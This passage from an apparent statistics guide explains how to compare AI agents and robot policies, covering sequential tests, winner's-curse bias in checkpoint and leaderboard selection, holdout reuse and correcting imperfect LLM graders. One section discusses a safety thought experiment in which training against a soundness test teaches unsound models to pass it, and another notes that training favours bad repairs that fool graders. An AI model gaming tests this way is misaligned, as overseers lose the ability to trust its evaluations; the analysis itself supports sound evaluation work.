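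With 100 shared bugs, the invented company has 80% power to detect a gap of about 11 points, provided the agents disagree on about 16% of bugs. If the company can't collect more bugs, it can run each agent several times on each bug and average the results. Averaging reduces run-to-run noise, which makes up a larger share of the remaining variation because pairing has already removed part of the variation between tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

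### Stopping when the result looks good

These calculations assume that the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once at the end. Checking the results along the way and stopping as soon as the difference is significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance to get one. A difference that is significant at trial 40 ends the test, even if it would no longer be significant at trial 100.

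If two policies are equally good, the bell-curve approximation gives a 5% test a false-positive rate of about 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. An evaluator who kept testing forever would eventually declare a winner even between identical policies. Adding trials because the first batch just missed significance causes the same problem. In simulations by Snyder and colleagues, running a standard test for comparing two success rates after every trial pushed the false-positive rate above its 5% limit.

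Waiting for a fixed total can be wasteful, though, especially with robots, where someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. *Sequential tests* let the evaluator check the results along the way and stop early. They set a stricter standard for each check so that the total false-positive rate stays within the limit. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, describe a way to convert any fixed-size test into a sequential one. At each step, the evaluator calculates how likely the planned test is to end in a significant result if the policies perform equally well in the remaining trials. Once that probability is high enough, the evaluator can stop.

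### STEP, a sequential test for pass or fail

Snyder and colleagues designed their test, STEP, for small robot evaluations. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator fixes the false-positive limit, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy.
2. STEP spreads the limit evenly over the trials. With a maximum of 50, each trial can add 0.1 percentage points of false-positive risk.
3. Before any trials take place, a computer goes through every possible pair of success counts at each stage. It calculates how likely each pair would be if the policies were equally good, for about 100 values of their shared success rate.
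4. It marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points while keeping the accumulated risk within budget at every one of those rates. The least likely pairs use up the least risk, so it marks those first.
5. The evaluator runs one trial of each policy, looks up the current counts, and either stops and names the better policy or continues. If the trials run out first, there is no verdict.

The guarantee requires pass/fail results and independent trials drawn from the same distribution throughout. The maximum number of trials must also be set beforehand, but setting it high adds few trials. In a towel-folding comparison, raising it from 50 to 500 delayed the decision only from trial 19 to trial 23.

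The table shows when STEP would have stopped on recorded trials. The false-positive limit was 5% for the physical robots and 1% for the simulated ones.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Maximum per policy | Trials per policy to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late versions of a policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
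| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

On cube stacking, STEP needed 32% fewer trials than the better of two earlier sequential tests, which needed 329. This was its largest improvement over those tests. They did about as well as STEP on the easy comparisons, and one was slightly faster on the eggplant task. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that even a near-optimal test would need about 500 trials per policy for 80% power, if the true rates matched the observed ones.

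The towel trials used five starting positions ten times each, so they are better evidence about those five positions than about towel folding in general. STEP uses only the total successes for each policy, so running both policies on the same tasks doesn't improve its comparison. That matters little for robots whose trials vary anyway, but a comparison of the coding agents would lose the benefit of pairing.

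### Beyond pass or fail

A robot that completes nine tenths of a task and one that never moves both score zero on a pass/fail measure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1. The evaluator keeps a running measure of evidence that the new policy is better, starting at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

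1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

ξ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend only on earlier results. The evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better when the evidence reaches 1 divided by the false-positive limit (20 for a 5% limit).

The evidence grows and shrinks like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the new policy is better, with ξ setting the size of the bets. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. That limit holds however many trials are run, so the evaluator can check the evidence after each one.

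With pass/fail scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, the evidence is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does. It otherwise stays the same, so only disagreements count, as in McNemar's test. The coding agents' 13 wins and 3 losses would bring it to 1.5¹³ × 0.5³ ≈ 24, just enough to stop. But a company that also wants to know whether the new agent is worse needs a second measure, which grows when only the old agent succeeds. To keep the total false-positive rate at 5%, each measure then has to reach 40, so 24 is no longer enough. McNemar's two-sided test was significant on the same data, but a test that allows stopping at any time needs stronger evidence.

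If the new policy is no better, the test will wrongly favour it at most 5% of the time. The probability that a declared winner is really no better is different, because it also depends on how many of the policies being tested are real improvements. One theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* describes the 5% as this second probability.

Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on recorded comparisons of two robot policies over five physical tasks, with up to 50 trials of each policy per task. The researchers who ran the original trials had divided each task into equally weighted subtasks beforehand, giving six to eight possible scores.

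| Method | Measure | Physical trials used, of 500 | Simulated trials used, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | pass or fail | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE | pass or fail | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE | partial credit | 286 | 598 |

Most of the reduction in trials comes from scoring partial credit, since STEP remains the better test for pass/fail results. An older general-purpose test also did slightly better than N-SCORE on partial-credit scores from the physical robots, using 260 trials. On an apple-cutting task, 50 trials per policy were too few to separate the policies by success rate, but N-SCORE separated them by partial credit after 29.

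However, partial credit doesn't measure how often a policy finishes the task. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake policies flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but finished the whole task in only four. A policy like that could make more progress on average than its rival and still complete fewer tasks. A buyer who needs finished work should treat partial credit as supporting evidence and look at the success rate separately.

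### When only 10 to 50 trials are affordable

Small evaluations can reliably detect only large gaps between policies. If the two success rates are equally far above and below 50% and each policy gets separate trials, 80% power requires a gap of about 59 percentage points with 10 trials per policy, 43 points with 20 and 28 points with 50. An evaluator who can't run more trials should calculate the detectable gap beforehand, because it may be too large for the comparison to be worth running.

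A comparison of two policies should report the counts and an interval for the difference. In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' examples, two policies placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. For samples this small, Newcombe's method builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals, which are 43% to 82% for the first policy and 48% to 85% for the second. The lower limit for the second policy's advantage, in percentage points, is 5 − √((70 − 48)² + (82 − 65)²), or about −23. The same calculation in the other direction gives an upper limit of 32, so the data are compatible with either policy being much better.

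When two policies' results are less even, a Bayesian calculation can show more directly how likely it is that one is better. In the pancake task, two other policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. From the Beta posteriors for the two success rates, Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated an 11% chance that the second policy was actually better. That chance of error may be acceptable when choosing which policy to develop further, but it is too high to justify announcing that the first policy is better.

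With so few trials, one disputed result can change the outcome. Three of the researchers watched a robot empty a cup of ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend writing detailed criteria for success and for each subgoal before testing. An evaluator who decides on partial credit after seeing the results can choose, even unintentionally, the subgoals that favour the preferred policy. The researchers also recommend alternating the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which is running.

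When two policies' success rates are too close to rank, descriptions of their failures can still give a developer something to act on. In the energy-bar trials, the first policy failed seven times, six of them because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second policy picked up the bar every time but failed six times because it didn't put the bar on the tray.

When several policies are close, the evaluator should report them as tied. Badithela and colleagues applied AnyRank to 5,106 trials of seven robot policies, limiting the chance of any wrong ordering to 10%. AnyRank tied the top five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46, and placed the other two below them. The method used for the benchmark's public leaderboard produced a complete ranking from the same trials, but it had ordered the second to fifth policies differently after only 2,450 trials.

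## Choosing a checkpoint and reusing the evaluation set

A training run usually saves many *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy from different points in training, and the developer has to pick one to release. The obvious method is to test them all and keep the one with the highest score. That score tends to be higher than the checkpoint's true success rate, even if training never used the test tasks and the grader makes no mistakes. The method may still be a sensible way to choose.

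### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the invented company tests ten checkpoints on 100 fresh bugs each, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of each score is 4.6 points, so some checkpoints will score above 70% by luck. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 77%. With only 20 bugs per checkpoint, it averages about 85%. Either way, the company releases an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. This upward bias in the highest score is called the *winner's curse*.

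An ordinary confidence interval around the best score doesn't account for this bias. It misses the true rate whenever the luckiest of the ten checkpoints scores more than 1.96 standard errors too high, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time. Testing more checkpoints makes the bias worse. With 100 equally good checkpoints, the best score on 100 bugs would average about 81%.

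These figures assume that the checkpoints' sampling errors are independent, as they would be if each checkpoint attempted its own bugs. If all ten attempt the same 100 bugs, the bugs' difficulty largely cancels out, as it does in a comparison of two agents, and only the luck specific to each checkpoint affects the choice. If the scores of any two checkpoints have correlation r, the average bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). At the correlation of 0.58 between the company's old and new agents, the bias falls from 7 points to 4.6, and at 0.9 it falls to 2.2. The winner's score will still be too high if the batch is easy and too low if it is hard, but the two are equally likely, so this is ordinary sampling error.

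When the checkpoints differ in quality, part of the top scorer's lead is real and part is chance. Picking the top scorer can therefore improve the released agent, even though the score may be too high for the company to advertise as the agent's performance.

### Training, choosing and reporting

A developer can use a test to train a policy, to choose between finished policies, or to report how good the chosen one is. Training uses the scores to change the policy over many updates, while choosing uses them only to decide which policy to keep. Scores used for reporting should have no effect on the policy.

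AI safety researchers have debated an example that shows how much the difference between training and choosing can matter. In it, a developer has a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce a sound model, meaning one that behaves as intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of sound models pass and 90% of unsound models fail.

Suppose the developer picks methods at random and keeps the first model that passes. Out of 100 models, 10 are sound and 90 are unsound, and nine from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being sound. Since 18% of models pass, the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

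Now suppose the developer rewards models for passing the test during training, and an unsound model that fails needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that small change rather than make the model sound. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10% of those that pass are sound, the same as with no test. This 10% is a judgement about what training would do, unlike the 50%, which follows from arithmetic.

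One objection is that the methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being sound. But each failure is evidence that none of the methods works, so a model that passes on the second attempt has only a 10% chance of being sound, and one that passes on the third has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with a sound one only 10% of the time overall.

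Developers also usually look at which earlier models scored well and try something similar, rather than picking methods at random, and they aim for the highest score they can get. Choosing this way resembles a slow form of training and can also overfit the test, although researchers generally find the problem much milder. A test also helps less if it is worse at telling sound models from unsound ones. If 1% of models are sound and they are only twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound.

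A third reply is that training on the test may sometimes be better than using it to choose between models. Suppose training on it raised the share of sound models from 10% to 60% but made every model pass. The test would be useless for choosing, yet the developer's first model would have a 60% chance of being sound, compared with 50% under the original procedure. Whether this happens depends on whether training more easily makes a model sound or teaches it to pass without being sound. The developer would need another test to find out, because every model would pass this one in either case.

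When a developer chooses a model because it passed a test, the result of that test cannot show how often the model behaves as intended, since any model chosen this way would have passed. The reported rate has to come from evidence that the developer did not use in any way to improve the policy, including to choose the model.

### Loops that reuse a small evaluation set

A developer may pick once from ten checkpoints, but some systems select repeatedly, proposing changes to themselves and keeping those that score better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports measurements of how far the scores in such a loop drift from real performance.

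In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 items, the same in every round, and adopted the best version if it beat the current one. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out items that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses and design before starting and ran each setting eight times.

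The table gives averages in percentage points, with standard errors between 0.5 and 4.5 points. The real gain is the improvement on the held-out items. The last column shows how far the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain with 16, 64 and 256 items | Excess in final score with 16, 64 and 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7, 18.5, 24.2 | 17.3, 8.0, 1.4 |
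| 7B, TREC | 14.0, 19.8, 20.4 | 16.6, 5.4, 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6, 0.0, −0.5 | 13.2, 5.3, 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5, −1.1, 3.1 | 19.6, 12.2, 4.9 |

On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while the instructions got slightly worse. Larger selection sets made the scores more accurate on every task, though on Banking77 the change fell just short of statistical significance. The larger sets clearly improved the instructions only on TREC.

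Someone reading only the loops' own reports would have thought that the loops with 16, 64 and 256 items were about equally successful. Across all the study's loops, including some with newer or larger models, the average reported gains were about 17, 16 and 16 points respectively, but the real gains were 6, 10 and 14. The groups aren't exactly comparable, because the loops with 256 items all used the simplest acceptance rule.

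One reason for the inflation is that most proposals were not real improvements, and when few candidates are better, many of those that appear better are just lucky. In separate runs where the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items, between 4% and 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements, depending on the setting.

It seems natural to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared four rules:

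- *Greedy* accepts the best rewrite if it scores higher than the current instruction.
- *McNemar* also requires the improvement to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided McNemar test.
- *Select-then-confirm* picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it if it also wins on the other half.
- The *pilot-calibrated gate* uses earlier runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, shrinks the measured gain accordingly, and accepts the rewrite if the result is still positive.

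The next table gives the real gains with 16 items.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-calibrated gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. Averaged over the four settings, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it and the pilot-calibrated gate 2.1 points below, but neither difference was significant. The McNemar rule was too strict for 16 items because a rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses to pass. It accepted only three changes in 32 runs and missed most of the available improvement on TREC.

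Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the items may already make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Once an instruction that scored well by luck is accepted, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gain by 9.1 points on average, while later replacements of an already selected instruction overstated theirs by 5.2. This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

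The problem is probably worst for a system that is already good, because it has less real improvement left to find. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction, the first four runs with 16 items reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. The real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. With 16 validation items, GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, reported a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. This doesn't affect GEPA's published results, which its developers report on separate test sets. The study tested only changes to instructions, on tasks with simple scoring rules. Checkpoints of a coding agent could behave differently, though the reason for the inflation is the same.

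### Leaderboards

A public leaderboard also picks a winner from many noisy scores, which tends to bias the winning score upward. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. Corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench category with only 50.

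The method simulates the selection. For SWE-bench Verified, it draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, ranks all the entries on this sample, and records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 repetitions, it averages these excesses and multiplies the average by √(268/500), because a smaller sample is noisier and exaggerates the excess. The samples have to be smaller than the original because the observed gaps between entries are partly luck. With full-size samples, the method would count too much of those gaps as real and make the leader look more secure than it is.

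To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations with known success rates, it reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error for an individual winner fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction removes most of the average inflation, but it doesn't show whether a particular leader was lucky, because the amount subtracted depends on the rank and not on the entry.

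The correction also covers only the entries on the leaderboard, but a company may have tested many versions privately and submitted the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a finding that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release and published the best. Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead no longer counts as evidence that the company has a better model.

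A simple way to correct for choosing the best of several versions is to multiply the p-value by the number of versions. The top model on the first Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0045. Its lead therefore stays significant at the 5% level with up to 11 hidden versions, but not with 27. This correction is stricter than necessary if the versions resemble one another, because similar models tend to have similar sampling errors. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. After allowing for uncertainty in their other estimates, they calculate that the lead would remain significant with 27 versions only if the scores of every pair were correlated at 0.85 or more.

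Outsiders can't measure that correlation, and even for public models it depends on the method. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 for the score that a leaderboard would rank by. That score weights the benchmarks equally, so most of its noise comes from the smaller one, where the models' answers were less alike. When the researchers resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the figure rose to 0.92.

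Hidden versions hardly matter for most claims on that leaderboard because the leads are too small to be significant anyway. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases where one company's model ranked just above another's, and in 391 of them the lead wasn't significant even with no correction. They recommend that leaderboards ask each company to report how many candidates it tested and provide a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any benchmark results. Their calculation doesn't cover a company that used the benchmark scores to design its next version.

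Heavy reuse of a test set does not always cause large errors. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that developers had reused for years. Accuracy on the new images fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, largely because of differences between the new and old images rather than overfitting to the old test. But those test sets contain tens of thousands of images, so luck can inflate the best score far less than in an evaluation of 16 or 100 tasks.

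### Getting a fair figure after choosing

The strongest remedy is a final sample that the company uses only once. The company chooses a checkpoint using one set of bugs, then runs only that checkpoint on a second set and reports the result, whatever it is. The ordinary standard errors and intervals apply because the second set did not influence the choice. If the company dislikes the result, retrains the agent and tests it on the same bugs again, it is now using the second set for selection too.

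Even a small final sample can be useful. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took a tenth of the computing that the loop had used to score candidates. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Most of the effort usually goes into collecting the tasks, since only one policy has to attempt them. Any company that keeps receiving new bug reports can get these tasks by setting aside next month's reports.

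If no more tasks are available, the company can split the ones it has, choosing the checkpoint on 50 bugs and reporting its score on the other 50. This method, select-then-confirm, gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen checkpoint if used once, but the standard error at a 70% success rate rises from 4.6 to 6.5 points. The choice of checkpoint also becomes less reliable. With only 20 bugs, both halves would be too small to be very useful. The method also loses its advantage if the company keeps reusing the confirming half. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, where the confirming half was reused in every round, the final selection scores were still 10 to 18 points too high.

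A developer can average scores over several splits of the questions, so that the result depends less on one lucky or unlucky split. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of questions that the prompt search never used. In each of ten random splits, SIREN gives more weight to the prompts that do better on half of the questions, then calculates the weighted average score on the other half. The average over the ten splits estimates how well this way of choosing prompts works, which may differ from the success rate of the one prompt a company would deploy.

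That difference affects the paper's main comparison. The top prompt's own score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target, depending on the subject and search method. But SIREN's default weights are almost equal, so a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%. The target is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a company that deploys the best prompt should expect to beat it. Some of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is probably real quality, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps can mix estimation error with differences between the rules. The guarantees for SIREN's intervals apply only after the shortlist is fixed.

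Statistical corrections like Xu and colleagues' need only the result of every candidate on every task, so they suit a buyer or researcher who has a leaderboard's data but can't test the models. They work less well as a substitute for fresh tasks. Hu and Tang tried shrinking each reported gain using only the loop's own records. With 16 items, this nearly eliminated the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points, almost twice the error from 64 fresh items. In particular settings, the corrected gain was on average as much as 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high.

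### A holdout set that can answer many questions

These methods are awkward for a developer who wants to consult the same held-out tasks hundreds of times during a project. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this called *Thresholdout*. The developer consults the held-out tasks only through the algorithm, which reveals as little about them as possible.

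The developer has free access to one set of tasks, the open set, and can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. A question might be "What is this checkpoint's success rate?" Before the first question, someone sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, a noise level and a budget B. Thresholdout then works as follows:

1. It adds a small random amount to the threshold, so that the developer can't work out exactly where it lies.
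2. For each question, it checks whether any budget remains, and stops answering if none does.
3. It calculates the checkpoint's success rate on the open set and on the holdout set.
4. It compares the gap between the two rates with the threshold, after adding fresh noise to the threshold.
5. If the gap is no larger than the threshold, it returns the rate on the open set. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
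6. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout rate plus some noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold in step 1.

A developer overfits a holdout set by learning which choices happen to do well on it. Thresholdout reveals little of this information, and its noise keeps any single task from affecting an answer much. The budget limits how many times the developer can learn an actual holdout score. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal a large gap.

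Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a label assigned by coin toss, so no method could truly be more than 50% accurate. An analyst who combined 500 of the features that seemed to predict the label in both sets measured an accuracy of over 63% on the holdout set. When Thresholdout controlled access to the holdout set, the analyst no longer overfitted it, and the reported accuracy was correct to within the 4-point threshold.

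The formal guarantee requires much more data than this experiment used. To get 100 answers that are all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, a developer would need a holdout set of about 55 million tasks under the theorem. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings. The method has worked in tests, but it has no usable guarantee at ordinary sample sizes.

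The invented company could not use Thresholdout with 100 bugs in each set. At a 70% success rate, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 6.5 points, so it would exceed a 4-point threshold by chance more than half the time and quickly use up the budget. The training tasks could not serve as the open set either, because the agent does much better on them and nearly every question would reveal a large gap. Thresholdout makes more sense for a benchmark operator with many thousands of automatically graded tasks and many people submitting models.

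A simpler way to limit what developers learn is to tell them only whether a new version beat the old one. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) does this for agents that repeatedly modify themselves, and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions can produce 1,024 sequences. If the developer divides a 5% error limit equally among them, each test gets a limit of about 0.005%, and a new version must beat the old one by about 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. This is practical when there are many tasks and the improvements are large. A company with 100 bugs would approve very few new versions this way. It would do better to choose among versions freely and keep its next batch of bug reports as a final sample for testing the one it chooses.

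## Correcting for an imperfect independent grader

The independent grader passed 72 of the invented agent's 100 repairs, but it sometimes passes a bad repair or fails a good one. If the company knows how often the grader makes each mistake, it can estimate the true success rate from the pass rate. To measure these error rates, people label some repairs by hand and compare their labels with the grader's verdicts. These repairs form a *calibration set*.

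### From pass rate to success rate

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of good attempts that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad attempts that it fails. Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so it passes 95% of good repairs and 20% of bad ones. If the true success rate is θ, the expected pass rate is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

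Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. For the coding agent, it gives (0.72 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, or 69%.

The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The grader fails three or four of about 69 good repairs and passes six of about 31 bad ones. The mistakes would cancel exactly at a true success rate of 80%. This grader's pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above. An agent that succeeded 20% of the time would get a pass rate of 35%, while a perfect agent would get 95%.

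### Whose mistakes to measure

A grader's specificity depends on the bad repairs it judges. Suppose the company measured the 0.80 specificity on repairs the model made before training. Training favours bad repairs that get past the training grader, and some of those may fool the independent grader too. If half of the trained agent's bad repairs fool the independent grader, its specificity is now 0.50, and the same 72% pass rate implies a success rate of 0.22/0.45, or 49%.

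The company can't tell from the 72% which of these cases applies. It has to hand-label the trained agent's own repairs, on bugs from the population the company cares about. The correction treats these labels as the truth, so they should apply the standard that matters, such as whether a maintainer would accept the repair.

Error rates can also vary when nobody has trained against the judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. One answer always came from Claude Opus 4. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, specificity was 0.74 when the other answer came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it came from Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on about 50 hand labels, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

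### What the correction costs

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the grader's error rates also come from a sample. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance. With n tasks that only the grader has marked, and a separate calibration set of m₁ good and m₀ bad attempts, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary sampling error of the pass rate. The other two come from uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity. Dividing by the square of a number below 1 magnifies all three terms, and the effect grows quickly as the grader gets worse.

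If the company has hand labels for 50 good and 50 bad repairs, and the grader marks 100 other repairs, the standard error is 7.0 percentage points. Lee and colleagues adjust each count much as the Agresti–Coull shortcut does, and their 95% interval runs from 55% to 84%. The ordinary Wilson interval for 72 out of 100 was 62% to 80%.

If the grader marks 2,000 repairs instead, the standard error falls to 3.9 points. It can't fall below 3.7 however many repairs the grader marks, because the company estimates the grader's error rates from only 100 hand labels.

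The company could also ignore the grader and have people label 100 randomly chosen repairs. At a success rate of 69%, the standard error would be 4.6 points. The grader therefore helps only if it marks many more repairs than people can, in this case more than about 460. With only 100 fresh bugs, the company should have people check every repair.

A random sample of 100 repairs would contain about 69 good ones and 31 bad ones, rather than 50 of each. This makes little difference to the standard errors, which become 7.1 and 4.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the balance to shorten the interval, but nobody knows which repairs are good until someone has labelled them. It would be easy to add bad repairs by deliberately breaking code, but this would measure how the grader handles that code rather than the agent's own mistakes.

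A grader must be fairly accurate for this correction to beat hand-labelling. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with unlimited grading. If both are 0.90, the correction beats hand-labelling for true rates between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of preferences between answers.

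The added noise can even make a ranking worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores put six Chatbot Arena models in the correct order in 86% of random splits of the data. After a correction based on hand labels for 10% of the data, the order was correct in only 46% of splits. When 40% of the data had hand labels, the corrected scores gave the correct order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

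### Using the hand labels twice

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses hand labels only to measure the grader. If the labelled repairs are a random sample of the agent's work, they are also a direct estimate of its success rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from that direct estimate and uses the grader to improve it:

estimate = h + λ(p − c)

Here h is the share of the hand-labelled repairs that people approve, c is the share of those same repairs that the grader passes, and p is the grader's pass rate on all the other repairs. The number λ sets how much weight the grader gets.

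Suppose the company collects 2,100 fresh bugs, and people label a random 100 of the repairs and approve 66. The grader passes 70 of the same 100, including 63 good repairs and 7 bad ones, and 72% of the other 2,000. The higher pass rate on the others suggests that the labelled sample had a slightly lower share of good repairs than the full set, so the estimate should be a little above 66%.

Even a badly biased grader doesn't bias this estimate, because its mistakes affect p and c equally on average and cancel in the difference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any λ fixed in advance. The original PPI sets λ to 1. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. This λ is close to zero when the grader's verdicts have little to do with the truth.

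Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate fits the same formula with λ = 1/J, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table applies each method to the invented data.

| Method | λ | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0 | 66.0% |
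| PPI++ | 0.76 | 67.5% |
| PPI | 1 | 68.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.34 | 68.7% |

For pass/fail grades, the PPI++ figure is simple to calculate. People approved 63 of the 70 labelled repairs that the grader passed (90%) and 3 of the 30 that it failed (10%). Over all 2,100 bugs, the grader passed 1,510 repairs and failed 590. Adding 90% of 1,510 to 10% of 590 gives about 1,418 good repairs, or 67.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this calculation is equivalent to PPI++ with the best λ.

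The next table compares the methods' standard errors, in percentage points, when people label 100 randomly chosen repairs. The figures come from Lee and colleagues' variance formula and similar formulas from Chen and colleagues, and assume that the best λ for PPI++ is known. In every row, the grader's pass rate is 72% and its sensitivity is 0.95.

| Specificity | Other repairs graded | Hand labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
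|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
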